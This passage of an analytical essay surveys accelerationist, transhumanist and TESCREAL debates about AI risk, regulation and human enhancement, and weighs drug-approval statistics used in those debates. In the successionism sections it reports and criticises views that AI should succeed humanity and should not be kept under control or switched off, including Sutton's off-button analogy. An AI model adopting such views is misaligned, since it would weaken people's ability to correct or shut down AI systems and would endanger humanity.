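This is a good reason to let many companies try different things, as long as the failures are survivable. But selection improves only the quantity it selects for, which in this example is growth. If companies run entirely by AI grew faster than companies with human staff, selection would gradually fill the economy with companies that employed nobody.

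The English philosopher Nick Land, whom Verdon and bayeslord credit in a footnote, expects something like this. According to Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, Land regards capitalism as an artificial intelligence already at work, one that runs on human brains only until it can get better hardware. People built the economy to serve their purposes, but he thinks the pursuit of more capital and intelligence has become an end in itself. He wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". Cautious transhumanists can accept much of this as a warning, whereas Land sees no point in resisting the process and at times cheers it on.

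### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, borrows Land's phrase for this process but expects the opposite result. In October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which describes a "techno-capital machine" of markets and inventions that has raised living standards for hundreds of years. He insists that it serves people: "All the machines work for us." He names Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the movement's "patron saints", along with Ray Kurzweil and Adam Smith.

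Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can supply it indefinitely. He thinks free markets direct technology better than planners do because the people closest to the customer have the useful knowledge. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else.

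The estimate strongly supports innovation in general, but it is less reassuring about dangerous inventions, because if the public receives nearly all of a new technology's benefits, it may also suffer nearly all of its harms.

Andreessen also argues that people will always have well-paid work. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because an hour of her time is worth more in the operating theatre. But the principle doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If using an AI for a week of secretarial work costs one pound, counting what the AI could have earned elsewhere, nobody will pay a secretary much more than a pound for that work. Human wages would stay high only if AI remained scarce or people wanted certain things done by humans.

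Andreessen says little about existential risk. He lists the term with "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management" as names for a "mass demoralization campaign" that has lasted six decades. This claim concerns the motives and effects of such talk, and could be true even if the danger were real. He had argued against the danger itself four months earlier in another essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, writing that AI is a machine and will no more come alive than a toaster will. That would be a good reply to someone who feared that AI might develop an instinct for conquest, but Yudkowsky's argument depends only on a system being good at pursuing goals, which a system can be without being alive, as a chess program is when it defends its king.

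Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and blames it for the failure to build enough nuclear power stations, which he considers perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 of them by 2000. Andreessen also says the principle was invented to stop nuclear power, although historians usually trace it to West German policy on air pollution. His complaint about nuclear power doesn't depend on that history, because countries that rejected it often burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have.

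Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing an AI which would have prevented deaths "is a form of murder". His examples of such deaths include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He is right that delay can kill, but murder requires an intention to kill, and a regulator who holds up a new medicine to test it doesn't have one. The accusation also assumes that the AI would save more people than it killed. If it turned out to be lethal, the people who had hurried to build it would be at least as guilty by Andreessen's standard as those who had tried to delay it.

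### Growth for whom

Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence matters equally in brains and in machines. By contrast, they find transhumanism too centred on human beings, and they expect future generations to regard it much as people now regard the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Verdon calls himself a posthumanist and thinks that intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars.

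The contrast with transhumanism is less clear than Verdon and bayeslord suggest. Many transhumanists aren't strongly attached to biological bodies either. They hope to move their own minds onto computers, and Bostrom's largest estimate of the future population assumes that most people will live there. But they want people alive today to be able to make that move, which Verdon and bayeslord don't require.

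Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on those who go further, whom it calls AI successionists. They believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that it would be wrong to keep it under control, even if humans died out as a result. In September 2025 a group of them met at the New York Academy of Sciences for a symposium on the "Worthy Successor", organised by the market researcher Dan Faggella. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces a report in which he defines such a successor as an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future".

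Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it. He asks why people shouldn't let machines carry the flame if they could take it much further and have far better experiences than any human has had. One researcher from a large AI company told Vox that he could accept human extinction because AI systems learn from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them.

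Bostrom's arithmetic gives this view some support. If good lives add up and it doesn't matter whose they are, a galaxy of happy machines is better than a planet of moderately happy people. Bostrom avoids this conclusion by holding that existing people are not disposable, a moral judgement that doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Vox's reporter rejects the successionists' view because things are always valuable to somebody, and humans are valuable to themselves. But a conscious machine would be somebody too. The better reply is that even if new lives are good, people have no duty to die to make room for them, just as a childless couple has no duty to give up their house to a larger family.

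Successionists also need the machines to be conscious. Verdon and bayeslord say we needn't worry about intelligent "zombies", machines that think without feeling anything, because conscious minds would have an evolutionary advantage over them. They don't explain what the advantage is, and computers already beat people at chess without any sign of consciousness. If the successors turned out to be zombies, consciousness would die out, which would be a catastrophe by Faggella's own standard. Someone who wants a worthy successor therefore has nearly as much reason as Bostrom to avoid handing the world to machines that nobody understands.

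Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, compares AI systems to children. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked about AI wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Most parents hope their children will outlive them and make their own choices, but they don't want their children to kill them, and they would try to stop a child who was about to kill anyone else.

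Some people expect humans to survive but lose control of their future. In *AI: 'Handoverism'*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) describes the idea that humanity will or should hand control to AI gently and by choice. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone. He told her that this wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everybody dying, which he feared most. He shares Yudkowsky's fear, though not his near certainty, but is helping to build the technology because he thinks nobody can stop it and sees no better option.

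### The camps compared

The next table compares the three camps that welcome technological change. The accelerationist column often contains more than one answer.

| Question | Cautious transhumanists | Proactionary transhumanists | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the final goal? | Long, free and greatly enhanced lives | Continual improvement through choice and experiment | For Andreessen, abundance for people; for Verdon, more intelligence of any kind |
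| Must humanity survive? | Yes, though people may change beyond recognition | Yes, and people who merge with machines still count | Andreessen assumes it will; Verdon doesn't insist on it; successionists accept extinction |
| How dangerous is AI? | Dangerous enough to put safety before speed; almost certainly fatal with current methods, according to Yudkowsky | Risky, but people can manage the risk as they learn | Andreessen dismisses the danger; Land expects the end of humanity and doesn't object |
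| Who should decide? | Governments, acting together if necessary | Individuals and companies, subject to liability for harm | Markets, with as little central control as possible |
| Is human enhancement good? | Yes, and smarter people might make AI safer | Yes, and it is a matter of personal freedom | Andreessen wants AI to augment people; Verdon thinks the human form is too limiting to be the goal |

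The camps often agree on most technologies other than AI. Yudkowsky and More both think slow drug approval kills patients, and Andreessen's remark about murder applies the same reasoning to AI. Andreessen and More are also both angry about the regulation of nuclear power. All of them want a future with far more energy and intelligence than people have now, and none thinks human abilities should stay as they are.

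This common ground makes the dispute over AI harder to settle. To accelerationists, Yudkowsky's call for a ban sounds like the argument against reactors and medicines that both he and they rejected. He has to persuade them that AI is different, but opponents of earlier technologies also claimed that the ones they opposed were different.

### An accelerationist who fears AI

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes the existential risk from AI seriously because of his sympathy with e/acc. Like Verdon, he wants to understand society through physics, and he values technological change as a defence against decaying institutions. He thinks anyone who follows the accelerationist argument to its conclusion should expect humanity to be in danger. If human wishes already come second to economic growth, they would count for even less in an economy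 of superintelligent machines.

Hammond rejects the idea that the universe's tendencies give people a reason to further them. He imagines AI systems rearranging every atom in the solar system into one intricate crystal, which would be a remarkable physical achievement but of no use to anyone. He argues that energy makes work possible, but somebody has to decide which work is useful, so accelerationists still need to say what they are accelerating towards.

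Hammond disagrees with Yudkowsky about how the danger will arrive. Yudkowsky expects one system, or a few, to become overwhelmingly powerful. Hammond compares the spread of AI to water freezing, which begins at many separate points and spreads outwards from each. Printing and farming changed human life in this way without anyone planning the result. He expects AI's indirect effects to matter more in the long run than direct ones, such as help in designing a new disease.

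The comparison also gives him some hope. Physics may make a great change inevitable without determining what society looks like afterwards, and some of the possible results are much better for people than others. On this view, policy should try to influence how AI spreads as well as what the most powerful systems can do. But if Yudkowsky is right about the speed of the change, one system could determine the outcome before the change had reached most of society.

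Hammond doubts that most of e/acc's followers are true believers. He thinks they assume that AI will remain a tool and mainly want to express optimism. The Palladium article reports the same. Some of the accelerationists questioned for it said that technology had always been good and showed little curiosity about how anyone would control AI, while others understood the danger and accepted extinction. Many people who call themselves accelerationists may therefore agree with Yudkowsky that human survival matters most and disagree with him only about the facts.

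### Money and political influence

The movement's ideas spread largely through investors. Vox reports that Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer hardware company, Extropic. Another investor was the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who wants to found self-governing communities called network states. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* puts Extropic's funding at $14.1 million, which is modest by AI companies' standards.

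Andreessen has much more political influence. He switched his support to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and in January 2025 Sriram Krishnan, who had just left Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (organisations that raise and spend money on elections). It started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

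Little of this shows that politicians or donors have adopted Verdon's philosophy. A company that sells AI would want light regulation whatever it thought about entropy. An encyclopaedia entry, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, cites a New York Times report that President Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires led Andreessen to change sides. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White describes e/acc as a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's old impulses. This seems plausible for many of its donors, but it fits the successionists less well, since companies could not profit from human extinction.

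Vox considers successionism highly influential and notes that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, as did people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. But attendance is weak evidence of agreement. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing.

Accelerationists may have had more effect on what people in the industry feel able to say. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the writer Jasmine Sun describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, where it suggests a pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. She worries that progress on safety policy is hard when prominent people can't agree that humans should stay in control.

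### Whether opinions moved in 2026

By September 2026, leading figures in AI were talking publicly about slowing down. In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, Shultz (2026) doubted that they meant it. The following month, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

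*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity. If they were right, he had changed his mind since Larry Page called him a speciesist for rejecting that view. But Musk didn't say what should happen to the human "bootloader" afterwards, and people could send AI to other stars while still living on Earth. The post is better evidence of his ambitions for AI than of a wish for human extinction.

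Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) supports slowing the most advanced AI and sums up the case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The essay shows that an accelerationist can favour a slower pace, but it isn't evidence that Verdon or Andreessen has changed his mind.

The history of nuclear power suggests one reason why they might. Accidents at a few reactors strengthened public opposition and helped hold the industry back for decades. Suppose a serious AI accident would lead to a 20-year ban, and a six-month delay would make that accident five percentage points less likely. The delay would save a year on average, twice as long as it lasts, so even someone who cared only about speed should accept it. That person would want to resume once another accident seemed unlikely to turn the public against AI, whereas Yudkowsky would want to wait until somebody knew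 how to build a superintelligence that wouldn't kill everyone, which could take much longer.

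## Critics who see one ideology behind both caution and acceleration

Yudkowsky wants to shut down the AI companies that Andreessen wants to speed up, and each believes the other's policy would lead to deaths. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that cautious transhumanists and accelerationists nonetheless share an ideology that grew out of eugenics, and that both hope to see something "better" replace humanity. Torres spent years on the cautious side, in the movement to reduce existential risk, before turning against it.

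### Seven beliefs and one acronym

Gebru and Torres call the ideology TESCREAL. In Truthdig's public conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that they invented the acronym while writing a paper about the people who had shaped AI research, because they kept having to list the same overlapping movements. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, ran an institute that shared offices with effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

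The letters in TESCREAL stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world fairly soon. Cosmists, such as Goertzel, hope that people and machines will spread through space and redesign it. Rationalists belong to a community that Yudkowsky founded to study how to think more clearly. Effective altruists use evidence and arithmetic to find how to do the most good, and longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations.

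The paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, gives the paper's central claim that the values behind the pursuit of human-level AI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the evidence. The seven movements share ancestors and many members, and they promise either paradise or doom, as some religions do. Their leading figures put great weight on IQ, and some have made offensive remarks or supported the work of Charles Murray, whom Gebru and Torres regard as a scientific racist. Billionaires have given the movements money and influence.

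Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument. People can test a lift because they know what it is for, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They conclude that such a machine can't be made safe and that researchers should build systems with a defined purpose. This argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and Yudkowsky could accept most of it.

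The charge now comes up regularly in the dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who fear extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists it among the first group's objections to the second, along with the suspicion that rich people worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm that would also affect them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the charge, arguing that the humanity these movements promise to liberate doesn't in practice include Black people.

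### Eugenics by choice

Eugenics began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. His followers wanted people with traits they admired to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer, and American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people for this purpose. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. They date a second wave from the arrival of genetic engineering, which raised the prospect of changing people within a single generation, without selective breeding.

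The historical link to eugenics is real. Globaia, which publishes a digest of the paper, traces it through Julian Huxley, an early user of the word "transhumanism", who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But an idea's ancestry is weak evidence about what it implies now. Galton also developed regression, a statistical method that Gebru's field uses every day, and its origin doesn't make the method eugenic. The link is a good reason to check whether the old attitudes have survived. The remarks that Gebru and Torres collected show that some people in these movements hold them, though not how many.

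Whether transhumanism is eugenics depends largely on the definition. If the word covers any deliberate attempt to improve heredity, some transhumanist proposals qualify, and so does a couple's decision to screen embryos for a fatal disease. This is roughly what philosophers mean by "liberal eugenics", the label Torres applies to transhumanism. If the word means that a government decides who may have children, the Transhumanist Declaration opposes it, since it favours wide personal choice. Eugenics horrifies people mainly because of the coercion, whereas the resemblance Gebru and Torres point to is mainly the wish to improve humans.

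Torres replies that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. Competition could do this. If most parents in a city bought their children ten extra IQ points, no law would force a couple to do the same, but their daughter might get only the worst jobs if they refused. Private tutoring already creates some of this pressure, and most people respond by wanting better schools for everyone, not a ban on tutors. But a bad genetic change does more lasting damage than a bad tutor, because the daughter could pass it on to her own children.

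### About an inch apart

In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet square. Accelerationism and effective altruism are about an inch apart on it, and both are about three feet from the study of AI's existing harms, such as biased algorithms and exploited workers. Torres is referring mainly to the longtermists among effective altruists, since many others in the movement work on poverty or animal welfare.

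Both groups want a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and uses the energy of whole stars. Verdon and the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, both fear stagnation. MacAskill also wrote that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. The groups differ over how likely AI is to kill everyone and whether governments should regulate it. Verdon wants to maximise energy use, while longtermists want to maximise something closer to happiness.

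Torres's best evidence comes from people on the cautious side. Someone on X asked whether there was a version of e/acc that made exceptions for nuclear weapons, bioweapons and a few other things. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that the usual term for someone with that view was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Sam Altman as head of OpenAI, described himself as "basically e/acc" about everything except the attempt to build human-level AI.

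But how close two groups seem depends on which of their views are compared. Torres compares what people hope for in the distant future. Two doctors may both want a patient to live to 100 but disagree about whether a drug would cure or poison the patient, and that disagreement would matter greatly to the patient. On what governments should do about AI this year, Yudkowsky and Andreessen would be at opposite extremes, and Yudkowsky would be close to Torres.

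Torres ended the essay by calling the two camps equally dangerous in their own ways. This is hard to reconcile with Torres's later view that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. If that view is right, people trying to prevent superintelligence must be less dangerous than people trying to hurry it, unless the efforts to prevent it have brought it closer.

### Whether safety was a disguise

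In *Effective Altruism* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, writing as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, calls the effective altruism movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" and describes how transhumanism became respectable. By the late 1990s, the Extropians' hostility to government embarrassed transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to listen to them. In 2002 James Hughes, a leading figure in the World Transhumanist Association, advised his colleagues to abandon their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make the new technologies safe and available to everyone.

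Gleiberman argues that transhumanists then presented their aims as humanitarian work. Yudkowsky's institute told donors in 2002 that bringing about the Singularity was the most effective way to help the greatest number of people. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would add more healthy years than feeding the starving. Others stressed the danger of extinction. Gleiberman compares this to an inoculation, because admitting a technology's faults early protects it from criticism later. In Gleiberman's account, effective altruism completed the process by attracting newcomers with causes such as malaria nets, then introducing the most committed of them to the subject of AI.

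Some of this fits the evidence. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a researcher who runs larger surveys of effective altruists reports that members as a whole rank global poverty slightly ahead of risks from AI, but highly engaged members favour longtermist causes. A Trojan horse would produce this pattern, but so would honest persuasion, if people who spent longer with the arguments found them convincing.

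The dates count against the idea that safety was a cover. Bostrom urged Yudkowsky to take precautions in 1998, four years before Hughes's advice, and he did so on a mailing list of enthusiasts who didn't need reassuring. The movement didn't hide its enthusiasm afterwards either. The Declaration of Baily and colleagues calls for research on existential risk and on extending life in the same clause. Gleiberman herself quotes a 2018 footnote by Soares, who wrote that never building human-level AI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. Putting this in a footnote may suggest that he preferred not to discuss it, but he did publish it.

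Gleiberman makes two better criticisms, neither of which depends on anyone having hidden anything. The first is that differential technological development assumes somebody knows which technologies are beneficial and in what order they should arrive, and the people deciding this have tended to be a small group of wealthy, mostly white and male technologists. The second is that the movement has helped to create what it fears. In the conversation with Torres, Gebru noted that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Yudkowsky would have little reason to dispute this criticism, since he wants Anthropic closed.

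Gleiberman is less persuasive in accusing Bostrom of sliding from "this might happen" to "we must prepare now". The example given is Bostrom's 2003 statement that nobody could dismiss the possibility of machines with greater-than-human intelligence within fifty years, a claim that looked speculative then but looks modest today.

### What the 2025 book leaves out

*Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres's Truthdig review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses them of hiding a wish to see humanity replaced. The accusation relies on a distinction between terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, and final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. Torres believes Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent only final extinction, and concludes that our species would disappear whether or not anyone could control a superintelligence.

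Torres is right that Yudkowsky and Soares eventually want superintelligence, and the review quotes a 2024 report in which MIRI said it would be "tragic" if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't hide this. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they hope that researchers with enhanced intelligence will one day build a safe superintelligence, and they mention a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses".

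The review also quotes several of Yudkowsky's spoken remarks. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about being replaced by a better organism, only that the replacement wouldn't be better. He told Faggella that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun, he "would ultimately make that trade-off". Torres reports that Yudkowsky insisted nobody faces this choice. All Israel News' *Prominent transhumanist on Artificial General Intelligence* also quotes him as saying that worthy successors "will not kill us", a remark the review omits.

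These remarks show that Yudkowsky doesn't value the human species for its own sake, and that in a forced choice he would give up everyone alive for something he considered greater. Bostrom, by contrast, judges that existing people are not disposable. Yudkowsky's remarks don't show that he is planning such a sacrifice or is indifferent to whether people die. His 2007 essay is about saving individual lives.

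Torres also treats very different kinds of disappearance as the same. A language can disappear because someone kills all its speakers, or because the speakers' grandchildren all prefer another one. The second is a loss, and sometimes the grandchildren were pressured, but it isn't a massacre. Similarly, if every living person chose to become posthuman over several centuries, *Homo sapiens* would disappear without anyone having to die.

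It is fair to ask whether people would be free to refuse enhancement, and one of Yudkowsky's remarks is the strongest evidence for the eugenics charge. He saw a case for letting people alive now choose eternal youth without "brain upgrades". But he doubted whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once transhuman ones were possible, and compared it to deliberately having a "very crippled child". He proposed no law against it, but a society that agreed with him would put heavy pressure on parents. As Torres points out, the comparison also insults disabled people.

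### How far the beliefs go together

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in *Asterisk* magazine, Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share premises outsiders may miss. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares this to a medieval peasant noticing how much Republicans and Democrats agree on, such as choosing leaders by voting. Brennan's objection is that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven beliefs as if they accepted them all, though plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

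Gebru and Torres acknowledge in their paper that not everyone pursuing human-level AI holds these views. The remaining disagreement is about how closely the beliefs go together, and a few surveys provide relevant evidence. *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reports on members of the World Transhumanist Association. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) covers the audience of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank that Hughes directs. The Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) surveyed its own members, and the rationalists' main online forum regularly surveys its readers.

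| Group | Size | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| World Transhumanist Association members, published 2008 | Not reported | Almost a third expected "abrupt, cataclysmic" social change by 2040; 46% thought humans and posthumans could share one society |
| IEET audience, 2013 | Not reported | Almost half supported transhumanism and singularitarianism; a quarter supported only transhumanism; a third supported neither |
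| Readers of the rationalists' forum, 2023 | 558 | 28% called themselves effective altruists, 35% "sorta" and 37% not |
| Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2010 | 120 members | 77% were theists; all supported the Transhumanist Declaration |

Hughes's figures are the most useful because they show that hardly anyone supported singularitarianism without transhumanism, while about a third of the transhumanists didn't support singularitarianism. This fits Torres's description of transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle. It also fits Brennan's complaint, because many people accept transhumanism without the rest of the bundle. All the groups in Hughes's survey wanted more work on global catastrophic risks, so concern about catastrophe was not limited to what leaders told outsiders.

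The rationalists' survey had no question that named transhumanism, but it had one about cryonics, which is one of the Declaration's examples. Under 5% of respondents had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, another 29% would have liked to sign up, and 29% didn't want to. Their politics were mixed too, with 32% calling themselves liberals, 25% libertarians and 22% social democrats, whereas Torres describes longtermism as extremely libertarian. The survey does support the critics' account of who belongs to the community, since about 79% of respondents were non-Hispanic white and only four people, under 1%, were Black.

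Reynolds, a critic of transhumanism, overinterprets the 2008 answers. He infers that most members expected serious conflict between enhanced and ordinary people, but some of the 54% who didn't agree that the two groups could live together may have been unsure. All these samples are also self-selected, and none covers the staff of AI companies, whose beliefs matter most to the claim that the bundle drives the race to build AI.

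Other defenders dispute the charge on political grounds. Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh wrote an essay comparing the critique to a conspiracy theory and arguing that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing. They later discussed the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the critique to twentieth-century theological disputes about Christian visions of the end times. That may be good history, but it has the same weakness as tracing transhumanism to Galton, because a criticism can come from theology and still be correct.

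### Allies who oppose enhancement

Some opponents of advanced AI also want to stop human enhancement. Many are religious and object to the transhumanist picture of what a person is. Smith (2012), a lawyer and bioconservative writer, argued that transhumanism is fundamentally materialist, and cited an IEET poll in which 70.66% of readers were atheists or agnostics. The poll's percentages are consistent with a sample of only 167 people. The Mormon transhumanists show that belief in God doesn't rule out support for enhancement, though a group of 120 is weak evidence about believers in general.

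Jacob Rosenberg, an evangelical Christian writing for All Israel News, welcomes Yudkowsky's call to halt AI as a contrast to the "reckless rush to create digital gods". He rejects the rest of Yudkowsky's programme because he believes that people should not try to escape human nature and that God means to transfigure it. He also tells Christians that their task isn't to defeat the builders of AI through their own strength.

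Torres reaches a similar position without religion. In the Truthdig review, Torres calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a system that stays safe through endless changes to its own code with a perpetual motion machine. The comparison overstates what anyone has shown, because well-tested physical laws rule out perpetual motion and no comparable law is known for AI. It is still a fair challenge to people who assume that such a system is possible.

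Brennan objects that Torres has also called for slowing or halting technological innovation in general, and points out that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96% today. This is a strong reply to the general proposal but a weaker one to the review, in which Torres asks for a ban on superintelligence and wants the money to go to things like health care.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence that brought several of these groups together. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the nationalist political strategist Steve Bannon, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who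 has advised the Vatican on AI. The conditional wording helps explain how such different people could sign, since it was open both to those who look forward to a safe superintelligence and to those who find the whole idea monstrous and expect the conditions never to be met.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar offer on If Anyone Builds It. They tell readers who dislike enhancement that "we can still shake hands with you on shutting down frontier AI development", and that everyone can argue later about whether enhancing intelligence should be illegal or subsidised. The bargain is reasonable, because a bioconservative who thinks AI is about to kill everyone wants the same law they do, and neither side has to give up its beliefs about enhancement to get it.

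The argument may start sooner, however, because Yudkowsky and Soares want investment in enhancement now, and the same web page invites scientists and funders to get in touch. They also expect enhanced researchers to need years or decades to make superintelligence safe, so AI development would have to stay halted during the enhancement itself. Allies who oppose enhancement could therefore end up defending a ban on AI while its best-known supporters used the time to pursue enhancement.

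## Whether advanced AI is an exception among technologies

Yudkowsky, Andreessen and More agree that people who opposed new technologies in the past were usually wrong. Andreessen and More expect most fears about AI to look equally mistaken one day. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would differ so much from a vaccine or a steam engine that their history is a poor guide to it.

### The argument from the record

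Smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and electric power all had opponents who predicted harm. Vaccination went on to eradicate smallpox, and few people today would give up the other two. Yudkowsky's father used to say that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, governments would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. A reader who commented under *Raised in Technophilia* replied that something similar did happen, because "red flag" laws regulated early cars until they were almost useless. (In Britain, somebody had to walk ahead of the vehicle.)

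The early critics were partly right. Electricity killed people and burned down houses, and engineers responded with insulation, fuses and wiring rules. The record supports the claim that people can usually make a useful technology safe enough after it has hurt somebody. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe ought to explain why such repairs would fail, and More's proactionary principle makes that demand a general rule.

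### Where the drug figures come from

The record also suggests that caution can cause deaths. Yudkowsky's example in *Raised in Technophilia* is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. He writes that its slow approvals prevent 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs, but cause at least 20,000 to 120,000 a year by delaying good ones.

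These numbers almost certainly come from Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), but he gave them per decade. He estimated that every ten years the FDA prevented about 5,000 casualties and caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths. Yudkowsky's figures are therefore about ten times too high, although their ratio is right.

To estimate the cost of delay, Gieringer asked medical experts how much new drugs had contributed to the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977. He concluded that by the end of the period they were preventing between 50 and 102 deaths a year for every 100,000 people. Spread over 27 years, the lower figure means that drugs cut the death rate by a further 1.85 per 100,000 each year. If every drug had arrived a year late, the death rate would always have been that much higher. In a country of about 200 million people, the cost over a decade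 would be

(1.85 / 100,000) × 200 million × 10 = 37,000 lives.

The higher figure gives 76,000. Gieringer then adjusted the results for approval times of 8 to 19 months, and left tuberculosis out of his lowest estimate because the main drugs against it came before 1950.

To estimate the benefits, he compared drug accidents in the United States with those in other developed countries. He estimated that at their accident rate, the United States would have had about 1,000 more deaths and 8,000 more injuries in 30 years. That is about 3,000 casualties a decade, so his figure of 5,000 is generous to the FDA.

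Gieringer's estimate of the lives lost to delay is much weaker. Roughly three quarters of them are attributed to treating high blood pressure and preventing strokes. He admits that doctors made little use of blood pressure drugs until public education campaigns began, more than a decade after the first approvals, so earlier approval might have saved few of those people. He also says that most of the drugs behind the falling death rates reached the market before 1962, when delays were short. His figure of 21,000 to 120,000 lives is therefore a projection of how many would be lost to delay if later drugs were equally valuable, not a count of actual deaths.

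The comparison is also slightly uneven. Gieringer counts the whole approval time for a drug against the FDA, but credits it only with the accidents it prevents beyond those that foreign regulators prevent. Another of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that the figures omit the useless remedies nobody tries to sell because they would never be approved. On the other hand, Gieringer leaves out disabling illnesses that earlier treatment would have prevented, and drugs that companies never developed because approval cost too much.

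His best individual case is timolol, a heart drug. The FDA estimated that it could prevent 6,500 to 10,000 deaths a year from second heart attacks. The agency took seven months after the decisive study to approve it for that purpose, and at that rate, about 4,000 to 5,800 people died because of the delay. Few drugs are this important. Petrie-Flom Center's *Serious Risks from New Prescription Drugs* (2014) reports that independent reviewers judged only 8% of 946 new products clinically superior to existing treatments. Delaying the other 92% probably did patients little harm. Still, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* found that consumers gained $5 billion to $19 billion from later laws that sped up reviews.

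It is plausible, then, that American drug regulation has killed more people through delay than it has saved, but Gieringer's numbers don't establish it. They are also weaker evidence about safety testing than they seem. Congress tightened the rules in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. As the Cato Institute (2024) explains, the new rules mainly required companies to prove that their drugs worked, though many people assume they were about safety. The FDA had already been responsible for safety for more than two decades. Calls to halt superintelligence are about safety, so the effects of requiring proof that drugs work are a limited guide to what a halt would do.

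### How far a good record reaches

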